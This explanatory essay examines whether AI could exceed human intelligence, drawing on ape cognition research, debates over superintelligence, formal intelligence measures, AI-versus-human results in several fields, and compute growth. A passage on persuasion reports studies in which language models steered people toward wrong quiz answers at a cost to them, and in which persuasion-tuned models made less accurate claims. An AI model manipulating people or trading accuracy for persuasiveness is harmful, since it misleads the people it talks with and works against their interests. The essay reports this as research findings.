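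A larger memory can let a mind learn rules it couldn't learn before. To notice that the sequence ABAB repeats, a learner has to hold four items. After ABA, the next letter could be B, if the rule is to repeat AB, or C, if the rule is to alternate A with new letters. A mind that can hold only three items at a time never sees the evidence that would decide between the two, so it can memorise fragments but can't find the rule, however long it watches. Cantlon and Piantadosi ran a computer model of rule learning and found that it began to detect patterns only when it could use more than four or five items. Below that, no rule was shorter than the list it summarised, so there was no reason to prefer the rule.

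They also appeal to the theory of computation, in which machines with too little memory can't handle nested patterns such as matching brackets. A little more memory allows much deeper nesting. Checking a string of brackets by counting takes about 10 bits of memory for brackets nested a thousand deep and about 20 bits for a million deep.

Apes and humans would both fail at some depth, but a small increase in memory could greatly extend what a mind can do. This and the ABAB example make it quite plausible that, as Cantlon and Piantadosi put it, "differences in degree yield differences in kind". Cantlon says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* that people have underestimated how much such incremental changes can achieve.

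If so, Penn and his colleagues could be right that humans can do something apes can't, such as reason about relations between relations, but wrong about why. Humans might be able to do it simply because they can keep enough relations in mind.

### Testing children against apes

Another possibility is that humans are far better at learning from each other, but not much better at thinking in general. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose that age because the children could already talk but had not yet learned to read or do written arithmetic.

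The children should have been ahead on every task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans are specialised for culture. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as cups changed places, judging which of two quantities was larger, and using a stick to reach food. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person was trying to do.

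| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children and chimpanzees were equally good at the physical tasks overall, but the children were about twice as good at the social ones. The widest gap was in copying. After watching someone solve a problem in a way that wasn't obvious, most of the children could do it too, but hardly any of the apes could.

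Herrmann and colleagues regard this as strong support for the cultural hypothesis, but they note that children also did better at the physical tasks that involved working out a hidden cause, such as inferring from a noise that a cup held a reward. Humans may therefore be especially good at grasping unseen causes in general, including other people's intentions. Humans also designed and ran all the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. In earlier studies with the same social tasks, though, whether the animal's partner was a human or a member of its own species seemed to make little difference. The apes were also bolder than the children with unfamiliar people and objects, so shyness doesn't explain the result.

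I think the children's age is a bigger problem. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were about two and a half and had most of their mental development ahead of them. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, other researchers have argued that apes can do anything children can do until the children are about three. If humans gain a general advantage after that, a test at two and a half would miss most of it. The odd-one-out experiment suggests that they do, since children only slightly older learned the rule in less than a tenth of the trials that chimpanzees needed. So the 2007 study is good evidence that social learning comes early in humans, but much weaker evidence that general ability matters little.

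### What culture added

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans are smart because they share information in communities and across generations. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) calls this a kind of "cultural brain". On this account, a modern adult is smarter than a chimpanzee mostly because of knowledge that nobody could work out alone in one lifetime. Someone who knows how to smelt iron or solve an equation almost certainly learned it from other people.

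Each generation of other animals mostly has to start learning from scratch. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* explains that what animals learn is lost when they die, so only genetic changes carry information to the next generation. Humans pass on what they have learned as well as their genes.

A small improvement in copying could have made a great difference. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites experiments by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture becomes much more useful as people copy more accurately. Suppose each generation has a probability *p* of learning a skill correctly from the one before. The skill then lasts 1/(1 − *p*) generations on average, counting the generation that invented it. That is two generations at 50%, ten at 90%, twenty at 95% and a hundred at 99%. The longer a skill lasts, the more time people have to improve it or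 combine it with others. So a slight change in our ancestors as individuals might have been enough for knowledge to start accumulating instead of repeatedly disappearing.

The timing of human advances also supports the cultural explanation. People with brains much like ours lived as foragers for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a city. The growth of science and industry since then has needed hardly any change in the brain. If we measure intelligence by control over the world, much of the gap between us and chimpanzees arose very recently.

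But culture can't be the whole explanation. Yudkowsky imagines a device that transfers skills from one chimpanzee's brain to another's. He thinks that even with a million years to build on each other's work, the chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra. Somebody has to have the ideas before anyone can pass them on. It is also hard to tell whether culture came before our rise. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, warns against assuming that whatever sets humans apart today caused that rise. Chihuahuas are much more loyal and harmless than wolves, but this doesn't mean their ancestors succeeded because they were unusually loyal.

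Culture greatly weakens the argument from apes to machines. The Moon landing needed language, writing, a large population and centuries of accumulated science as well as human brains. The more we credit those, the less we can credit a modest improvement in the brain. Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors may have crossed an important threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, but he doubts that we have fully crossed it. Humans pass on knowledge slowly and imperfectly, and we can't copy an Einstein a thousand times. The printing press also seems to have brought greater gains than writing did, which would be surprising if nearly all the benefit came from starting to share knowledge.

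### Would the jump happen again?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has an influential reply to the evolutionary argument, quoted at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He says evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science, technology or passing on culture. Those abilities have little to do with succeeding as a chimpanzee, so it should be no surprise if a few simple changes would make a chimpanzee much better at them. Once such abilities became useful to our ancestors, natural selection favoured them and they improved quickly.

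Evolution also can't select a trait for its distant benefits. A talent for teaching might eventually let a species dominate the world, but natural selection acts mostly on individuals, and the individual teacher may gain very little. AI developers want useful systems from the beginning, so they would probably have looked already for any simple way to make their models much better at reasoning. Christiano therefore expects the usefulness of AI to improve much more smoothly than human abilities did.

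Ngo finds this plausible but far from conclusive. He tentatively gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only 30% that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. Researchers have also missed important ideas. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, the field dismissed neural networks, which now underlie all the leading systems. Ngo also points out that developers leave most of the detailed design to the training process, which they don't understand well. If they train a system on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader skills follow, they could produce an important ability by accident, much as evolution did.

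I think Christiano's argument is a good reason not to expect the same kind of jump just because it happened once. But the argument is only about how fast AI would improve. Small, steady improvements, all aimed at usefulness, could still produce a mind that differs from ours in kind.

### Can humans model every other animal?

Some people think humans have already crossed the last important threshold, and they cite how well we understand other animals as evidence. Biologists can usually work out what an animal wants, what evidence it used and why its plan succeeded, but animals can't do the same for us. We would expect this if humans had a general ability to model things and other animals didn't. If general intelligence didn't exist and every species had its own special way of thinking, we might expect to see octopuses carrying out successful plans that made no sense to us.

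That is some evidence of a threshold below us, but very weak evidence that there is none above us. Even if there were one, we could still model minds less capable than ours. To find out whether we can model any possible mind, we would have to try modeling one more capable than ours, and no animal has one. Explaining what an octopus does also took centuries of science, so our ability to do it comes partly from culture and not from a single human brain.

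Yudkowsky argues that if there is a real threshold of generality, humans are still below it. A mind above the threshold, as he describes it, could quickly give itself a good way of representing almost any solvable problem. Humans can do this for only some problems. We can grasp the number thirty-seven, which he thinks a chimpanzee can't represent at all, but many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. Universality doesn't help them, because a person can carry out a computation without understanding it.

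### Machines that inherit human culture

A language model starts from a very different position than an early human did. Chimpanzees have little accumulated culture to learn from and are poor at learning from others, and each problem makes the other worse. A model has much of humanity's written knowledge available from the start of training and improves by learning to use it. The competing explanations of our rise therefore lead to different predictions about what will happen next.

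If Yudkowsky is right that the step from apes to humans came mostly from better methods of thinking, an AI's design matters more than its training data. Two systems trained on the same text with similar computing power could differ enormously if one had a better way of forming concepts. A modest discovery about how to build minds might then make machines far more capable than humans, without new training data.

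On Penn's account, the important question is whether a machine can reason about relations between relations in situations unlike those in its training data. Human writing is full of analogies, so a system might reproduce many of them without being able to reason this way. A machine that could would have what sets us apart from apes, but there would be no particular reason to expect another leap. Another leap would require a further ability that differs from ours as ours differs from a chimpanzee's, and nobody has said what it would be. Comparing still longer chains of relations doesn't seem different enough, since mathematicians already do that on paper.

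The capacity theory gives more support to the idea of a new kind of intelligence. If apes miss patterns because they can't hold enough items in mind, humans presumably miss some for the same reason. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that some rules are too long or complex for people to understand, and they note that neural networks have sometimes gained abilities abruptly as they grew. A machine that could consider hundreds of interacting parts at once might discover rules that no person would notice. People might still be able to understand such a rule afterwards by writing it down and checking it a piece at a time. In that case, the machine could discover more than we can without necessarily being able to understand more.

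If culture explains most of the difference between apes and humans, the largest gain came from accumulated knowledge, which models already get from their training data and can't gain a second time. Models should do best on subjects people have written a lot about, and improve more slowly where nobody has written down the answers. Machines can also share what they learn with almost no copying errors, which should help them accumulate knowledge faster than we do. But once copying is nearly perfect, improving it further adds little, and progress depends on how quickly people or machines make new discoveries.

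## How far above the human level can performance go?

A machine that had learned everything people have written down might go on to do far better than any of us, or it might already be close to the best any mind could do. Some critics reject the question because "far better" assumes that minds differ along a single scale.

### Is superintelligence an empty idea?

The psychologist Steven Pinker, one of these critics, defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, in a debate that Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). By this definition, whether a basketball strategy is intelligent depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He expected engineers to build "just better and better gadgets", each good at its own job, rather than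 an all-purpose mind.

Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence, but he described a program that he thought almost anyone would call superintelligent. It would say whatever Albert Einstein would say, but think a thousand times faster. If it started with the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If there were also sped-up copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and thousands of others, the original humans would soon have little intellectual work left except to understand the results and put them into practice. If thinking is a form of computation, such a program is possible in principle, and the only open question is whether anyone can build it.

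Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing his not-so-good judgement on quantum physics and his proposal for a world government to end the threat of war. He also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster barely helps. Aaronson had a good answer to this. The simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for finding short cuts through the space of theories, as well as the extra speed. Pinker's other objection, that even a genius has to wait for experiments, is harder to answer. Aaronson himself pictured the fast Einstein waiting an excruciatingly long time, by his own clock, for human physicists to send back their data.

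Pinker's best-known argument comes from a second exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* He compared "superintelligence" with "superpower". Anyone can imagine and recognise Superman, but no single physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and cold breath. Steroids make people stronger and faster, but no dose will make anyone fly. We have machines that can fly and others that can see through flesh, but they use unrelated technologies, and nobody could have invented either by studying "superpower" in general.

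Aaronson answered that Pinker was conflating two complaints, that an idea is unclear and that it is physically impossible. A perpetual motion machine is a clear idea, but physics rules it out. Physics doesn't seem to rule out a mind that surpasses von Neumann in insight as far as he surpassed an average person. And since evolution built our brains under tight constraints and for other purposes, it would be odd if it had come anywhere near the physical limit. Aaronson also imagined a 19th-century sceptic hearing about a device that could do physics calculations, play music, send letters and keep accounts. The sceptic might reasonably have said that these abilities have nothing in common and that only a fantasist would expect one device to have them all. Computers can do all these things because they all turned out to be computation.

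Seemingly unrelated abilities sometimes share a common mechanism, but we can't tell whether they do just by listing them. Events since 2022 favour Aaronson. Pinker pointed out at the time that nobody was using GPT-3, an early language model, to answer email or write articles, and that AI's successes came from engineering aimed at one problem at a time. General-purpose models now do both tasks, and the same models write software and prove theorems. That is hard to reconcile with a future of separate gadgets, though it doesn't show that all these abilities will keep improving together.

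### Many dimensions

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly says he thinks minds are bundles of many abilities, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is unintelligent in most other ways. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Yet Kelly says people imagine intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a mouse at the low end, a genius higher up and a machine far above both. He expects AI to produce a great variety of minds that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman, much as aircraft fly in a way that no bird does.

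Kelly is right that intelligence has no single scale, but we can sometimes compare minds without one. If one mind is better than another at memory, planning, mathematics and everything else that anyone cares about, we can call it smarter without deciding how much each ability counts. Kelly replies that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general mind can't beat specialised ones at their own jobs. That may be true of a fixed amount of machinery, but it matters less for a mind that can make and use specialised tools, as a person does with a calculator. A machine also doesn't have to beat every specialised program to beat every human.

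Kelly also asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the limit of intelligence. He says temperature, space and speed are all finite, so reason presumably is too. But a limit on reason need not be near the human level. The limit on speed, for example, is the speed of light, which is about 24 million times faster than the fastest human sprinter.

Brock (2026) argues more narrowly, in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts, whatever it turns out to be. Psychologists do have a number, the general factor *g*, which they derive from the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Pinker defends *g* as a way of comparing people, but he likens it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines also tend to have better sound systems, but that correlation doesn't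 explain how engines work or how to build a "supercar". He seems right, because a correlation among humans, who all have roughly the same kind of brain, is a poor guide to machines built differently.

### A formula for general intelligence

Pinker said in the first exchange that no logician had ever set out what general intelligence would consist of. In fact Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had done so fifteen years earlier. They summed up the informal definitions of psychologists and AI researchers in a sentence, which is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

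Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. Formally it is just a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action, so it could describe a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. A game of chess is one environment and an exam is another.
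- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly doesn't.
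- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights favor agents that prefer simple explanations. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say the next number is 10. A polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but an agent that looked for such formulas would do badly in most simple environments.

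Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets full marks in the third and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. A mediocre generalist that earns 0.6 in the first, 0.3 in the second and nothing in the third scores about 0.16, more than 160 times as much. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had very little universal intelligence, since it would have been useless if someone had changed the rules.

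The formula also has a maximum, achieved by an agent that Hutter called AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, weights each by its simplicity, works out all the possible futures, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and even with K the planning would take far too long. Real machines can therefore improve only up to a limit.

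The formula doesn't show how far below that limit humans are. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the measure is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Legg and Hutter speculated that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

The scale is also partly arbitrary, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, formally, on which universal Turing machine runs it. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this choice can greatly change an agent's score, although Legg and Hutter had hoped it would matter little as long as the machine was simple. Someone could design a language in which the shortest programs describe worlds that reward a pointless habit, such as always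 turning left. An agent with that habit would get nearly the highest possible score. With other choices of language, AIXI itself scores close to the minimum.

A more practical problem is that an agent with built-in knowledge of our world could do better here than AIXI, which is designed for an average of all computable worlds and starts with no specific knowledge of this one. For example, a self-driving car whose designers have programmed in knowledge of roads doesn't need to learn from scratch what happens when it hits a wall. The formula is therefore a good answer to the claim that general intelligence is an incoherent idea, but a poor guide to how much better than us a machine could be at medicine or engineering.

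### Are people already close to the best possible?

François Chollet thinks people who expect enormous gains are wrong to measure intelligence by the highest skill a system reaches. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) treats intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. If one student needs ten lessons to learn what another learns in two, the second is more intelligent by this standard, even if the first has taken a hundred lessons and now knows more.

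A conversion rate can't improve forever, because a given amount of evidence supports only so many conclusions. In a later post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet says that raising intelligence is more like "making the ball rounder" than building a taller tower. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further polishing makes little difference. As Towell reads him, Chollet thinks that human intelligence is already close to the optimum, and that people can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect recall, by using notebooks and databases.

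Legg and Hutter had considered and rejected definitions of intelligence based on how efficiently an agent uses computing power. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. But their own formula favours agents that learn quickly from experience, which is the kind of efficiency Chollet cares about, so the two definitions are closer on this point than they look.

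The bigger problem with using Chollet's view to judge how well machines could perform is that skill depends on the amount of experience as well as how efficiently a learner turns it into skill. Pinker estimated that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training text, equal to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak quite well after three years. By that comparison, GPT-3 learned language thousands of times less efficiently than a child, yet its successors passed most people at many tasks that involve language. Even if machines never learn more efficiently than we do, they can read far more, and nothing in Chollet's argument limits what they could do with it.

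We also have little evidence that people are near the optimum. Towell mentions that humans score about 85% on ARC, Chollet's set of visual puzzles for testing how well a system works out a new rule from a few examples. But a human designed these puzzles for humans to solve, and would not have thought to include rules that people always miss, even if a better mind could see them at a glance.

Towell gives two reasons to think that such rules exist. The first is that, according to the "no free lunch" theorems, our minds can be close to ideal for only some problems, presumably the ones our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a handful of companions. The second is that a notebook extends our storage but not the number of things we can think about at once, which Towell puts at about seven. Someone can write down 500 variables but still has to compare them a few at a time.

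Imagine ten switches and a lamp that is on whenever an odd number of switches are up. A person who studied any nine of the switches would find no connection with the lamp, because the tenth can always reverse the result. Someone who looked at seven at a time could collect data for years and conclude that the lamp was random. But the rule fits in one sentence, and anyone who has read it can check it.

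Towell's real example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. The shape depends on how a very large number of parts interact, and decades of human effort with supercomputers had not produced a general solution. AlphaFold is good evidence that a machine can go well beyond us on problems with many interacting parts, but it is poor evidence about Chollet's ratio because it learned from a huge collection of protein structures that biologists had determined experimentally. So Chollet could be right about the ball, and people could still be far from the best possible performance.

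### People with tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would object that it is unfair to compare a machine with an unaided person. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that what people can do depends on their tools and knowledge, and hardly at all on biology. Our bodies and brains differ little from those of our distant ancestors, but we can now change the climate, and in that sense we are already "superintelligent" compared with them. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

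This is a reasonable claim about power, as long as the people add something. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess, a person teamed with a machine can hardly do better than accept whatever it recommends. If that happened in most fields, "people with the help of AI" would perform exactly as well as AI alone, and counting this as a human achievement would be misleading, so the claim depends on how many fields are like chess.

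Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real tasks are like chess, where computers far outperform people. They say that humans lose at chess because we are slow, and that most real tasks don't need fast calculation. They also think that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", the random part of the outcome that nobody could predict, and that people already perform nearly as well as this error allows. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

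### Chess, where the gap is enormous

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With equal ratings this gives 0.5. With a gap of 400 points it gives about 0.91, and with a gap of 800 it gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The best human players have ratings a little above 2,800 and the strongest programs are at roughly 3,600. (The comparison is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against each other.) In a match of 100 games, the world's best player could therefore expect about one point, perhaps from two draws and 98 losses.

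Suppose someone wrote a program 800 points better than today's best programs. It would beat them as easily as they beat us, but the expected score against a human would only rise from 0.99 to 0.9999. A human would lose nearly every game to either program and could hardly tell them apart, so once a machine is far enough ahead, its results against people no longer measure how good it is.

Performance in chess has a limit. Most experts think that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, in which case even a perfect program couldn't beat another perfect one. But that limit turned out to be far above the best human, even though people had studied the game intensively for centuries. So we should be wary of assuming that human experts in other fields are near the limit just because they have practised for a long time.

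Speed also explains less of this than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. When DeepMind's program AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, it examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second. Its advantage was in judging which positions were worth examining, a skill it had learned by playing against itself, and judgement is what humans are supposed to be good at.

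### Forecasting, where AI has drawn level

Forecasting is different because the world is noisy. Suppose that, given everything anybody could find out today, an event has a 70% chance of happening. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Somebody who always says 50% gets 0.25. A decent forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22, and a perfect one who says 70% averages 0.21. The perfect forecaster is barely ahead, and nobody can do better on average without new information.

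Recent forecasting results fit this picture quite well. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

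AI has matched the best human forecasters, and in one contest it beat the human entrants. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't *meaningfully* outperform trained people has held so far. Two seasons of near-equality after such a rapid rise could mean that both teams have reached the same ceiling, but they fit equally well with the programs passing the human level in 2026, and two seasons are too few to tell. Winning a single tournament doesn't settle it either, since luck has a large effect on who comes first in a big field.

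We can learn more without waiting by comparing the two teams' forecasts on each question. If both teams' forecasts were close to the best possible ones, they would also be close to each other. If the teams often disagree but do equally well on average, at least one is missing something the other knows, and a forecaster who combined their knowledge could beat both.

How much error is irreducible also depends on what a forecaster can learn. Suppose that half the events that look 70% likely to a good analyst have a 90% chance and the other half have a 50% chance. An analyst who can't tell the two kinds apart will have an average squared error of 0.21, however well calibrated. Telling them apart lowers the average to 0.17, with 0.09 on the first kind and 0.25 on the second. A machine that reads every local newspaper in a country might find distinctions of this kind, though probably not enough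 to make elections predictable years in advance.

### Diagnosis, where there was more room than expected

A sick person usually has a definite condition, even if it takes a long time to identify, so diagnosis should have less irreducible error than forecasting. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October, of its MAI-DxO system. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

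| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

On the hard cases, the physicians got 64 out of 100 wrong even though they could use reference materials, while the AI got 17 wrong. That difference is far too large for trained generalists working alone to be close to the limit. The result on the emergency cases matters more, because without it the system might seem to do well only on the rare diseases that medical journals tend to cover.

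It is less clear that the system has surpassed the medical profession as a whole. Hospitals send difficult patients to specialists, and several specialists together might have solved many more of the hard cases. Results from a simulation can also be misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate when its developer tested it, but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. MAI-DxO asked its own questions and ordered its own tests, so it doesn't have that flaw, but it hasn't yet been tested with patients who forget their symptoms or leave before the test results arrive.

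### Persuasion, where the right experiment is hard to run

Persuasion is difficult to measure because the results depend so much on what people stand to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experiments often measure only whether people believe something after talking to a machine, when they lose nothing by believing it. In one study with a real cost, the AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, but many people give money to charity anyway.

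*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders. People took an online quiz, earning more for correct answers, while either the model or another person chatted with them and tried to steer them to a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded. The model succeeded more often than the humans did, both for right answers and for wrong ones, and the people taking the quiz earned less when it argued for wrong answers.

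That counts against the prediction, but not decisively. The human persuaders were ordinary participants with an incentive to try hard, and a trained salesman or negotiator might have done better. The people being persuaded also didn't know they were acting against their interests. They accepted bad advice about a quiz question, and it is much easier to get people to do that than to hand over their savings when they know they shouldn't.

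*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, and better instructions made it up to 27% more effective. The most successful methods worked by filling the conversation with factual claims, but they also made those claims less accurate. If extra training can make a model half again as persuasive, the model wasn't near a ceiling before. But the experiments measured changes in stated political opinions, which may be much easier to shift than behaviour.

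### Noisy tasks and open-ended ones

In these results, how machines compare with people varies by task. The best machines are far better than people at chess, level with the best people at forecasting, well ahead of generalists at diagnosis, and better than amateurs at persuasion. The tasks differ partly in how much the result depends on skill. A chess result depends nearly entirely on skill, but many geopolitical events depend partly on accidents that haven't happened yet, which no amount of intelligence can take into account today.

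In a noisy field, a small advantage can still be worth a lot to someone who can use it repeatedly. A person who wins 51% of even-money bets looks much like one who wins 50%. But after 10,000 independent bets of the same size, the first has about a 98% chance of being ahead, and the second about 50%. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will never be much better than people at forecasting any one election, a slightly better forecaster could still do very well in markets or insurance.

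Open-ended tasks probably leave more room for performance above the human level, because they have no highest possible score, unlike forecasts and exams. Examples are designing a battery, writing an operating system and finding a theory of the brain. Physics sets some limits, since a battery can store only so much energy per kilogram, but people are often far from those limits and often don't know where they are. Similarly, a mathematical problem that nobody has solved in a century might have a proof that a better mathematician would find.

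Such tasks are also usually long, which makes small gains in reliability more valuable. In a project with 1,000 steps that all have to go right, someone who gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes the whole project about 37% of the time. Someone who gets each step right 99.99% of the time finishes it about 90% of the time. A test of single steps would show almost no difference between them, because both would score close to 100%. Real projects are more forgiving, because people notice mistakes and go back to fix them, but a machine could also be better than people at noticing mistakes.

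But getting near the limit of an open-ended task can take a long time. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because they don't contain enough of the right data. Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies limit how fast anyone can experiment on people, for example in drug trials. A machine might be much better than any human at designing drugs, but it could still take years to find out which of its designs work.

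## What would speed, memory and copying add to human-level reasoning?

Machines that reasoned about as well as a typical person, and never learned to think in any new way, would still have several advantages over us just by running on computers. Genewein and colleagues list six that grow as computers improve.

### Six advantages of running on a computer

A machine can take in and put out information much faster than a person. Current language models can read several books in seconds. Firms need layers of managers partly because no person can listen to ten thousand people, but an AI chief executive could talk to nearly every employee.

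A human-level AI can also think faster. A firm can hire more people, but it can't speed up their thinking. If each step of an argument depends on the one before, a thousand employees may take as long as the best of them would alone. More computing power can help an AI with such sequential work as well as with work that can be divided.

A third advantage is working memory, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that language models can generally process at most about a million tokens (fragments of words) at a time. That is roughly 750,000 words, longer than *War and Peace*. But this limit has hardly grown in two years, and models often do better with fewer than 200,000 tokens.

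An AI doesn't depend on one particular machine. It could move to a larger computer for a hard problem and move back afterwards. It could also carry on after its hardware wears out, whereas when an experienced employee dies or retires, the firm loses whatever that person never wrote down.

Exact copying may matter more than speed or memory. A firm that needs 500 more people who understand a project has to recruit and train them. With AI, it could make 500 copies of a system that already understands the project, including everything the system remembers. It could also start two copies from the same state, have them try different approaches, and keep the one that did better.

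Finally, copies can share what they learn. Copies of the same neural network can average the adjustments that each one's experience makes to its connections. If a thousand copies each perform one surgical operation, every copy can learn from all of them, whereas a human surgeon who operates once doesn't gain the skill that comes from performing a thousand operations. Genewein and colleagues caution that a recording of someone else's decisions doesn't always contain enough information to learn how to make them.

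### What ten years of growth would mean

How much these advantages are worth depends on how much computing power there is. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, by multiplying three trends:

- Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation every year.
- Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade.
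- Algorithms improve enough each year to do the same work with about a third of the computation, which is like having three times the hardware.

The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10. Growing tenfold each year for ten years gives a factor of 10^10, so someone who can run one copy of a system today could then run ten billion, more than the number of people on Earth.

Genewein and colleagues stress that each of these factors is uncertain and that the errors compound, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Over ten years, rounding 11.25 down to 10 reduces the final figure by a factor of more than three. Fivefold annual growth over the same period would give a factor of about ten million, and twentyfold growth would give about ten trillion.

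The spending trend looks the hardest to sustain. Growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies spending by about 9,500 in a decade. An industry that started at $100 billion a year would end up spending over $900 trillion a year, several times what the world economy now produces. So the ten-billion figure is better understood as an extrapolation than as a forecast.

Genewein and colleagues also give a more cautious calculation that leaves out spending. In it, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a given piece of AI work by about three quarters each year. Work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 AI agents wrote a 100,000-line program for about $20,000. At the same rate of decline, that job would cost about $20 in five years.

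Even on the cautious estimate, anyone who can afford one human-level system today could afford a million in ten years. In practice there might be far fewer copies, because better systems may need much more computation per copy, and companies may use their computers for research instead of running copies.

### Better equipment or a better mind?

Some people think "superintelligence" is the wrong word. Researchers who explain why machines will surpass us mention fast chips, large memories and instant sharing of knowledge, none of which is a new way of thinking. On this view, the machines would have ordinary intelligence with much better tools. They could still be dangerous, because a machine with ordinary faults could do enormous damage before anyone noticed.

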